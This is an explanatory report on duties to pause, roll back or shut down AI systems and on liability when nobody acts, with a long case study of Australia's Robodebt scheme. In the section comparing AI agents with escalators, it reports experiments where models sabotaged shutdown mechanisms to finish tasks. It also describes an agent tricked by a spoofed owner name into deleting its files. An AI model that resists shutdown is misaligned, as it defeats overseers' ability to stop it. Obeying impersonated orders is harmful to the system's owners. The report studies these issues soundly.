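# Duties to Pause, Roll Back or Shut Down AI Systems, and Responsibility for Failing to Act

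## What a duty to stop is, and why failing to act can be a wrong

A duty to stop is a binding obligation to halt a system when a stated condition holds. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the duty can fall on the company that develops or supplies a system (the provider), an organisation that uses it in its own work (the deployer), or a public body that supervises them. Other fields have long had such duties, but they are rare for AI. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) found binding stopping requirements in only seven of forty AI governance instruments, and no stop in about four fifths of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm.

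People responsible for an AI system can err by leaving it running when it is harmful (a missed stop) or by halting it when it should have continued (a false stop). Much of the public debate concerns the "kill switch", a device that would halt the system. This report is mostly about who has to use it, on what evidence, and who is responsible if nobody does.

### Kinds of stop

"Stop" covers several measures that differ in how much they take away and whether anyone expects it to be restored.

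- A pause is a temporary halt, with the decision about resuming left for later. In January 2013 US regulators grounded the Boeing 787 after two incidents with its lithium-ion batteries, and let each aircraft fly again once its operator had modified the battery system.
- A rollback replaces a deployed version with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering.
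- A shutdown ends a system's operation altogether, as the Australian government in 2020 ended Robodebt, an automated scheme for claiming back welfare payments.
- A withdrawal ends supply to new users. If a company takes an app out of the app stores but the app goes on working on phones that already have it, the company has withdrawn it and done nothing more.
- A recall reaches the people who already have the product, by taking it back or disabling it. US vehicle law uses the word more loosely. When the federal safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the recall was a software update sent over the air, and every car stayed on the road.

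A further measure, compelled deletion, requires a company to destroy a model it has already built. The US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), used it against Everalbum, which made the photo-storage app Ever. The agency alleged that Everalbum had told users it would apply face recognition only if they switched the feature on, then switched it on by default for nearly everyone outside three US states and the European Union. It also alleged that the company kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement, which became final in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. As Perez points out, an order to destroy only the photos would have left the company with the face-recognition model it had collected them to build. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent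 setting face recognition settlement* quotes Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, who wrote that the order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

The FTC's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, combines several kinds of stop. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the agency's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, some with people enrolled because of events thousands of miles away, and employees acting on the alerts followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. In the settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance and had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The order also imposes a duty to stop in the strict sense, requiring Rite Aid to discontinue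 any automated biometric system of this kind if it cannot control the risks to consumers.

### Duty, power and capacity

Discussions of a kill switch often conflate a duty to stop, a power to order a stop, and a capacity to stop. A power is legal authority, usually held by a court or an agency, to make someone else halt a system. A capacity is the technical and organisational means of halting it. Any of the three can exist without the others, as many examples in industrial safety law show.

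A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger in a chemical plant cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to petition a federal court. A worker who sees the same danger may refuse to do work that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him, but his refusal doesn't shut down the plant. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California began requiring refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

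Regulators usually have the power to act but no duty to use it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Legislators can add a duty to the power. For example, the European Union's Seveso Directive on major industrial accidents requires national governments to ban a site from operating if they find serious deficiencies in its safety measures.

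A party may also have the power to order a stop but lack the capacity to ensure it happens. Everalbum and Rite Aid each had to confirm deletion in a sworn statement, but Perez notes that outsiders cannot readily check such a statement, since a company can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in moments. With AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, the permissions needed to stop them for good may be split among different companies, so that no single company can do it alone.

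Even a person who has both the duty and the means to stop may fail to do so. Pilots must abandon a landing and go around if the approach is unstable, and they have the controls and training to do it. But they go around in only about 3% of such approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites.

### Perez's four questions, and the escalator

Perez argues that a stop is an institutional practice more than a device, and that any rule for stopping has to settle four questions:

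1. What can be halted, at what point, how fast, and with what collateral harm? (Perez's term is "technical affordances".)
2. Who may halt it, under what conditions and against whose objection? ("Interruption authority".)
3. What evidence is enough to justify a halt? ("Epistemic triggers".)
4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a halt? ("Epistemic standing".)

The red stop button beside an escalator is the simplest case. It halts the whole machine at once, which is usually safe. Anyone may press it, and the evidence for doing so is a person visibly in trouble, which takes no expertise to recognise.

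Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about twelve people walked past before someone called the emergency number, roughly eighteen minutes after the fall, and that transit staff took more than twenty-two minutes to reach him. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button, and an employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. The district attorney's investigation was still open in May.

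The transit authority then reminded the public that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency", according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, and ran a campaign about the stop buttons. In July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. This time the person ahead pressed the button, and the rider came away with a hand injury, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). The campaign may have helped, but one rescue is weak evidence that it did.

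An escalator's emergency stop button can also do harm, because the stop is abrupt enough to throw riders off their feet. London's railway byelaws therefore punish people who use emergency systems without reasonable cause. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator buttons unpublicised for fear of pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. A conspicuous button is easier for both rescuers and vandals to find, so whoever decides how conspicuous to make it is also setting a policy on missed and false stops.

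The answers get worse as the technology gets more complicated. Perez compares four cases:

| | What can be halted | Who may halt it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once | Anyone present | A visible hazard | Any bystander's |
| Chemical plant | The process, but only in a set order; an abrupt halt is dangerous | Qualified operators; agencies and courts | Thresholds fixed in advance in standards and licences | Certified experts' and officials' |
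| Railway | One train, with effects on the others | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers can both trigger and check it | Triggers for each role, in rule books | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agents | Parts of the system; effects elsewhere persist | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the firm's own judgement | Scattered among developer, deployer and user |

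Unlike the other machines, an AI agent can act against an attempt to stop it. Perez cites a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The tests were contrived, so they show that this behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Perez also points out that a model only produces output, which a conventional program turns into actions. Someone can still halt the agent by revoking that program's passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes. Agents can also stop when they should not. In another case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's and nothing in the system checked who was entitled to give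 the order.

### How law treats a failure to act

Judged by Perez's questions, the stop at Davis station had everything it needed, but the passers-by had no obligation to use it. Under the common law of England and most of the United States, a stranger who could easily rescue someone but doesn't is usually free of legal blame, whatever people think of the conduct. France and Germany make it a crime to withhold easy help in an emergency, as do a few US states in milder form. But under the common law, an omission is a wrong only if there was a duty to act, and that duty must have a source.

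Statute is the clearest source of a duty to act. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives online platforms forty-eight hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown in it. A platform that does nothing breaks the law when the time runs out.

Control of a hazard can also create a duty to act, even for someone who did not cause it. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council in London, lightning had set fire to a tall tree on the defendant's land. He felled it and left it to burn itself out, but the wind revived the fire and it spread to his neighbours. He was liable because he knew of the danger and could have put the fire out at modest cost. Nuclear law is stricter still. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the operator of a nuclear plant is liable even for harm that third parties cause, if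 the operator failed to put adequate security in place.

Someone who creates a danger, even by accident, must deal with it. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), the defendant fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, although he had started the fire by accident, he did nothing about it once he knew.

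Finally, a duty can come from an undertaking on which others rely. In *Mercer v South Eastern and Chatham Railway* (1922), a railway company routinely locked a crossing gate when trains were near. When it left the gate unlocked one day, it was liable to a man who took this to mean that the line was clear. It is unsettled whether a court would treat an AI company's published safety commitments in the same way.

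Once a duty exists, following common practice is a weak excuse for neglecting it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. The court found a breach even though few tugs had one at the time, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI standards may carry legal weight in negligence cases even where no statute requires them.

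The tugboat case is also relevant because the tug's owner was running a business, and its omission was a careless way of running it. The owner was therefore not a bystander. A company that leaves an AI system on is in a similar position. It pays for the servers, answers the requests and collects the revenue, so "doing nothing" is a poor description of its conduct. The lenient rule for bystanders fits other people better, such as an outside researcher who notices a fault or an employee in another department. A regulator with a power to stop the system but no duty to use it lies somewhere in between.

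### The argument that inaction is a governance failure

The following premises set out the claim that leaving a harmful AI system running is a decision for which someone is responsible. They concern an AI system and a person or body, P.

1. P controls the system, in that P can bring about its halt.
2. P knows that the system is causing serious harm or is likely to, or P has a duty to find out and would have known by doing so.
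3. A workable stop exists, which P can carry out in time and which leaves things in a safe state.
4. The expected harm of letting the system run is greater than the expected cost of stopping it, including any harm the stop itself does.
5. Therefore, if P lets the system run, that is a failure of governance for which P is answerable.

The argument's conclusion follows only if we add the principle that anyone who meets the four conditions ought to act. The law on hazards under a person's control comes close to this principle, but the law on bystanders contradicts it, at least where the only "control" is a button within reach. The argument therefore depends heavily on what control means. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes the principle in its definition of control, which is an effective capacity, held by identifiable people and institutions, to detect a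 serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time, "with accountability for failing to exercise that capacity when required". By that definition, a company in which nobody is accountable for failing to stop a system has already lost control, even if every switch works. The definition is a proposal about how to organise institutions and does not prove that the duty exists.

The premise about knowledge includes a duty to find out, because a firm could otherwise avoid responsibility by staying ignorant. The FTC charged that Rite Aid did not test the accuracy of its face recognition before using it and had no procedure for tracking false matches afterwards. Such a firm can truthfully say that it did not know the error rate. Kierans and colleagues report a similar finding about Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where two scholars described a "strategic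 overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

For the comparison of harm and cost, negligence law has a standard form, named after the American judge Learned Hand. As Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, sets it out, a party is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. (This P is a number, not the person in the premises.) If halting a system for a month would cost $2 million, and running it for that month carries a 10% chance of a $50 million loss that the halt would prevent, then the expected loss is $5 million and the halt is worth its price. Money already spent on the system appears nowhere in the formula.

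In practice the doubt is often about whether the system is harmful at all. Let q be the probability that it is. Let M be the net loss from a missed stop, and F the net loss from a false one. Stopping has the lower expected loss when qM > (1 − q)F, that is, when

q > F / (F + M).

If a missed stop is ten times as bad as a false one, stopping is right once the probability q that a stop is needed passes 1/11, or about 9%. If a false stop is ten times as bad as a missed one, q has to pass about 91%. People who agree on the evidence can therefore disagree about stopping because they weigh the two errors differently.

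Htin proposes that courts explicitly treat inaction after deployment as a wrong, so that a developer that leaves a known vulnerability unpatched would be negligent, much like a car maker that fails to issue a recall. An update sent over the network costs far less than a physical recall, so the burden of precaution (B) is small and the developer has little excuse for delay.

### Objections

Stopping a system can cause harm, sometimes more than it prevents. On the night of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic when its locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off the locomotive's fuel and switched off its breakers, as railway instructions directed, which left nothing running to supply the air brakes. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them, so it rolled into the town and exploded,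 killing 47 people.

Stopping can also do economic damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second order with the same effect. Perez cites an estimate of 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast and a fall of about 71% in deepwater permits, though some of that decline might have followed the blowout even without the suspension.

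A defender of the argument can answer that comparing the harm of continuing with the burden of stopping already accounts for such losses. That is correct, but it assumes that someone can estimate them beforehand. Also, if the law punishes officials for failing to stop a dangerous system but not for stopping a safe one, their safest course is to stop any system they have doubts about.

Another objection is that warnings look clearer afterwards than they did at the time. In November 2014, alarms at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in some equipment. Staff blamed a common, long-standing problem with condensate in the vent pipes. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Anyone who reads the alarm log today knows which explanation was right. Htin argues that this hindsight bias is especially bad with AI. An engineer can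 find a sheared bolt after a mechanical failure, but often nobody, including the developer, can reconstruct why a neural network failed. Without a causal explanation, a court is tempted to infer negligence from the accident itself.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome, by checking whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. They warn that judging by results alone leads surgeons to keep their death rates down by refusing very sick patients. For their remedy to work, staff need to record objections before the decision, because a record written afterwards shows that dissent was heard but not that it could have changed the decision.

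The last objection is that there may be no P. When the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator each control part of the means of stopping a system, each can truthfully say that it could not have stopped the whole. A similar problem arose in *Holzhauer v. Saks* (1997), where Maryland's highest court refused to infer that a store had been negligent when its escalator stopped suddenly and a rider fell, because anyone might have pressed the button. Delegation has the same effect within a single organisation, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think control is lost this way more than through machines resisting it. They want every consequential decision to have a named person with the authority to stop, and they want protection for those who object. They model this protection on Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line without being punished.

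Naming one person as responsible also carries a risk, because that person may be blamed for other people's decisions. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. The driver was streaming a television show, but the job was to watch a system that rarely needed watching, which people do badly. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for a person in that position, who takes the blame for a design that someone else chose. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that they do not want one person to answer for a whole institution's failure, and they ask that the person named be senior enough for the naming to matter. But a company chooses whom to name, and it has a strong incentive to choose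 someone it can spare.

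## Robodebt: an unlawful automated system that the Australian government kept running

Under Robodebt, the Australian government used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. The scheme started with pilots in 2015 and went national in September 2016. It produced unlawful debts until November 2019, many of them for money that nobody owed. Government lawyers had pointed out its central flaw before it began. The government ran the entire scheme and could have halted it at any time, unlike companies that each control only part of an AI agent.

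Most of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry in which the former judge Catherine Holmes heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview chapter of her findings.

### How averaging produced false debts

Australia calculates working-age benefits by the fortnight, so someone who earns nothing in a fortnight can be entitled to the full payment for it, even if they had a good income earlier in the year. The tax office's income figures are less detailed, because employers only have to report which financial year a worker's pay was for.

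The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink, had compared the two sets of records for years. When the records did not match, an officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers handled about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. Robodebt extended the checks to 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years and removed officers from most of the process. Each person got a letter telling them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the result as their real income.

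Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then has no work from January to June and lawfully receives a benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year, which has 26 fortnights.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

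She correctly reported no earnings while on benefit, but averaging assigned her A$1,000 of income in each of those fortnights. Under a simplified benefit rule, she receives A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by A$450, so over 13 fortnights the system would calculate an overpayment of A$5,850. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$6,435 even though she owes nothing.

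If the employer had reported the employment period as July to December, the system would have spread the pay over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. Correct dates would not help a casual worker whose hours vary within a job. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

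Recipients could in principle correct the figures, but the demands reached back about five years, and the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Many letters went to old addresses, and staff had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the annual total because it was accurate, but were not warned that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

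Robodebt matched records and did a division that anyone could check by hand, without using machine learning. It matters for AI because officials had handed decisions about hundreds of thousands of people to a machine, and then had to decide whether to leave it on. The scheme ran nationally for more than three years. Because the fault was so simple, officials cannot excuse this by saying the system was too complex to understand.

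### Warnings before the launch, 2014 to 2016

The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. When Human Services first proposed the idea in late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, Human Services officials told ministers in a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

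By 3 March the warning had gone, and officials wrote in the draft proposal for cabinet that no legislation was necessary and that the method of assessing income would not change. They did not mention averaging. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March. Legislating would have meant asking Parliament to change, retrospectively, the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition.

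It also thought that nobody closely involved could have believed averaging had been dropped, because the number of reviews was unchanged and the expected savings were almost the same. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging when he knew it would. But it was not satisfied that he meant to mislead the cabinet committee, since colleagues might by then have persuaded him that legislation was unnecessary.

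The pilots gave the department another chance to stop while that was still easy. Only about 40% of the people contacted in 2015 responded, so Human Services could foresee that averaging would decide most cases. It went ahead without properly evaluating the pilots and despite known faults in the software. The last stage of the trial release had involved about 1,000 people, but from September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week.

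### The outcry and the pause, December 2016 to January 2017

Within three months, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from debt collectors. One report was about a young man's suicide. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister responsible, Human Services Minister Alan Tudge, explaining that averaging was producing the errors. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, an employee of the department, tried to raise concerns internally.

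Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems with recipients' experience of it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The department could make those repairs, and meet its own conditions for restarting, without changing how it averaged income. The scheme resumed later that year. The CPSU, the main public service union, reports in *Union calls for Kathryn Campbell to lose APS honour* that a public service inquiry later found that Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (the most senior official) of Human Services, had caused the resumption when she knew or ought to have known that debts were inaccurate.

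Ministers publicly defended the scheme as a way to recover money from people who did not deserve it. The Royal Commission accused Tudge of using the media to discourage criticism, the Goulburn Post reported. The commission also found that Christian Porter, who had replaced Morrison at Social Services, should at least have asked his department for any legal advice it had.

Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the beginning of 2017. According to the Australian Government's response to her report, the department carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two later versions of the scheme. About four fifths of the reviews therefore came after the fault was public knowledge.

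### The ombudsman's clearance, 2017

In January 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry that covered whether the scheme was legal. At a meeting on 16 January, Social Services officials did not tell his staff about the 2014 advice. The department then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that Human Services could use averaged income "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The Royal Commission found that the lawyer had been under pressure.

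Social Services gave the ombudsman the new legal opinion but withheld the one from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, the department handed over the 2014 opinion and wrote that Human Services had since resolved the legal problem by changing the process to let people correct the figures. But the plan had always given people that opportunity. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in these exchanges.

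In April 2017 the ombudsman reported many technical problems but did not question the legal authority for averaging. Human Services employees had contributed substantially to the report. Ministers and officials then cited it against every critic, including a Senate committee that wanted the scheme paused. The ombudsman's investigation may therefore have made the scheme harder to stop.

The ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his follow-up report. The department had also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to help repair the scheme. PwC prepared a critical report, and the department paid for it but never took delivery.

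### Tribunal decisions and an unfinished opinion, 2017 to 2018

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, although the debt notices did not explain how Human Services had calculated the amount. Several tribunal members cancelled debts, ruling that averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services disagreed but did not appeal. It obtained other evidence in those individual cases, as the tribunal directed, and kept averaging everyone else's income.

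This was possible because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so one person's successful appeal did little to help the next. Under the departments' own arrangements, Human Services should have referred the decisions to Social Services, which could have appealed and obtained a clearer ruling. But an appeal risked a loss that would apply to the whole scheme.

Human Services finally referred one such decision in mid-2018. The tribunal member had relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal. Social Services asked an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, whether averaging was lawful. In August the firm advised in a draft opinion that it was not. Holmes considered that the department should at least have sought advice immediately from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. Social Services never had the draft finalised and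 did not act on it. One of its lawyers, Anne Pulford, agreed in evidence that the department left unfavourable advice in draft.

### The court cases and the halt, 2019

In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. In March, lawyers at the Australian Government Solicitor's office advised the Department of Human Services that income averaging could not establish her debt. The department recalculated her debt to zero in the hope of ending the case, instead of arguing the point and obtaining a ruling. It also took steps to consult the Solicitor-General.

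Renée Leon succeeded Campbell as secretary of Human Services in 2017. InQueensland's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023) reports that the Royal Commission found some of her actions in the Masterton litigation were "designed to avoid public and political scrutiny of the scheme". Her new minister, Stuart Robert, received a brief on the case on 11 June 2019. Officials told him that an adverse decision would mean considering new legislation or different administrative arrangements, according to a passage of the Commission's report quoted on the blog North Coast Voices.

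In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over matching periods. According to Leon, Robert at first dismissed her calls to end the programme. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. Shortly afterwards the government settled a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and accepted a court declaration that averaging could not establish a debt.

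The government finally acted five years after the first legal advice and fifteen months after the Clayton Utz draft. It did so because it faced the prospect of a public ruling, which had not accompanied any of the earlier warnings.

### Savings, ministers and unwelcome advice

The government expected the 2015 package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. It then twice extended the scheme to cover more years of income, the second time in the December 2016 budget update, as complaints were coming in. It extended the scheme again in the 2018 budget, expecting to save another A$373 million.

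When a budget already counts a scheme's savings, anyone who proposes to stop the scheme appears to be creating a loss, and each extension makes that loss look larger. The effect is similar to the escalation of commitment that psychologists have studied in experiments, although a budgeted saving is not strictly a sunk cost, because nobody has spent the money. Robodebt's saving was largely imaginary, since the government would have to repay whatever it had collected unlawfully. By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recovered A$785 million, and it later refunded A$746 million. On those figures the scheme lost A$567 million before any compensation. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives a higher figure for the cost to government agencies, A$971 million.

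Holmes also described pressure from ministers, mostly as a general climate and seldom as direct orders. Before becoming prime minister, Tony Abbott had told an interviewer that he wanted to instruct the public service from "day one". Morrison called himself a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Holmes was struck by how far officials would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". A later inquiry into the officials' conduct agreed, saying that some of them "lost their way" in their "dogged pursuit to deliver on a government priority" (The New Daily, *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report*, 2024).

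In such a climate, a lawyer who stays silent can keep a scheme from being stopped. The Royal Commission found that Annette Musolino, Human Services' chief counsel, knew in 2017 that the legal case for averaging was weak and did not tell the department's executives, because she knew they did not want such advice. It also found that when Leon questioned whether the scheme was lawful in 2018, Musolino overstated the arguments in its favour. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared Musolino of corrupt conduct.

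### What a stop would have cost

Officials had some grounds for caution about stopping the scheme. The 2014 lawyers wrote only that averaging "might" be inconsistent with the law, and departments receive tentative legal warnings about many lawful programmes. If departments shut down a programme after every such warning, people would lose services they were entitled to. After April 2017, officials could also point to the ombudsman's report, which was a reasonable defence for someone who knew nothing else, but not for anyone who knew what Social Services had told the ombudsman.

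Pausing Robodebt would also have done unusually little harm. If averaging had turned out to be lawful, a pause would mainly have delayed the recovery of genuine debts. Those debts would not have expired in the meantime, because Parliament had removed the six-year limit on recovering them in 2016. The department could also have kept checking for overpayments by having officers review the most likely cases by hand, as they had before. Failing to pause an unlawful scheme meant false demands on people with little money and, eventually, refunds. If that was ten times as bad as pausing a lawful scheme, a 9% chance that Robodebt was unlawful would have justified a pause. The chance was surely much higher after an outside law firm had concluded that the scheme was unlawful.

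### Refunds and compensation

In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund or cancel debts based wholly or partly on income averaging. The Solicitor-General had advised that the government could not defend a central claim in a class action. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021 and valued it at about A$1.8 billion, but nearly all of that was refunds and cancelled debts. New compensation came to A$112 million. According to Money magazine, 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50. Lawyers for the class later sought to reopen the settlement because of new evidence about officials' conduct, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay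 a further A$475 million.

### Who answered for it

The Royal Commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter of its report. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released a summary listing the recipients: the Australian Public Service Commissioner, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the federal police and the Law Society of the Australian Capital Territory.

The public service inquiry came closest to punishing a failure to stop the scheme. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that twelve of the sixteen current and former officials investigated had breached the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in all. Leon was responsible for 13 of those breaches. The Nightly's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code* reports that Leon was too slow to tell her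 minister and colleagues about the Solicitor-General's advice and failed to stop income averaging. Information Age's *Failure of government* reports that the inquiry also found she had misrepresented the department's legal position to the ombudsman in March 2019.

Leon answered that she was disappointed and stood by what she had done to "bring the robodebt program to an end". The scheme did end while she was secretary, yet she had more breaches than her predecessor, who had launched it. The number of breaches is a poor measure of blame, but the comparison shows that an official who moves too slowly to stop a system can fare worse than one who never considers stopping it.

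The inquiry found 12 breaches by Campbell, including that she had "created and allowed a culture" in which the department did not consider problems. She rejected all the findings, said she had relied on advice from Social Services, and called herself a "scapegoat". The inquiry cleared her of two serious allegations, finding no proof that she had misled cabinet or ordered staff to stop preparing legal advice.

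Both secretaries had left the public service, so the commissioner could not impose penalties on them. ACOSS notes that they must disclose the findings if they apply to work there again. Some serving officials were fined or demoted, but none lost their jobs.

The anti-corruption commission received referrals about six people: Morrison, Campbell, Musolino, Withnell, Wilson and Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official. In April 2024 it decided to take no action, partly because it thought it was unlikely to find new evidence. More than 1,200 people complained. The commission's inspector then found that its head, Paul Brereton, had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A retired High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that the commission should investigate all of them.

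The investigators held private hearings on 35 days and found new evidence. Their report, published in March 2026, found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result. Witnesses made the most important admissions in hearings where the law required them to answer but barred prosecutors from using their answers against them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the remaining evidence would leave a reasonable doubt.

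The two inquiries disagree most sharply about Morrison. In the sealed chapter, which the government has now published, Holmes wrote that he had failed in his "ministerial responsibility to ensure that cabinet was properly informed", as quoted by WSWS (2026), a socialist news site. Kylie Kilgour, the deputy commissioner who led the later investigation, did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading, and found no breach of honesty or good faith. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this as clearing him of the allegation that he had misled cabinet. The inquiries differ partly because an anti-corruption body looks for dishonesty or breach of trust, so it may clear a minister who did his job badly by not asking questions he should have asked.

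In several of the defences, one party relied on another. Kilgour accepted that Morrison could rely on his officials. Campbell said she had relied on Social Services, ministers relied on the ombudsman, and the ombudsman relied on what Social Services had told him. Such reliance is normal in a large government, but here it left very few people who thought stopping the scheme was their job. The Australian Public Service Commission blamed "a relatively small number of public servants". Holmes thought officials' culture "is set from the top down", which puts more of the responsibility on ministers.

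Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported that all the bodies that received referrals had finished their investigations by March 2026. At the end of 2026, the formal consequences for individuals were still the code-of-conduct findings, which carried modest penalties, and two corruption findings. The corruption findings concern misleading colleagues and the ombudsman. Only the disciplinary findings against the two secretaries directly concern a failure to stop the scheme or a decision to restart it.

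### Recommendations and the missing duty

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, and the government accepted 56 in full or in principle. None would oblige anyone to halt an automated system on evidence that it is unlawful or seriously harmful. A few come close:

- Staff should not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless legislation expressly allows them to. This is a duty to pause, but only for one debt at a time, and the debtor has to set it off. Most people in the 2015 pilots never replied.
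- Departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. Social Services would have had to decide what to do with the Clayton Utz draft by November 2018, a year before the halt. It could have complied by writing down a reason for leaving the draft unfinished.
- Officials should attach any legal advice about the need for legislation to proposals for cabinet. That might well have stopped Robodebt before it began, but it does nothing about a system already running.
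- The government should consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Holmes did not propose that it should have the power to order a stop.

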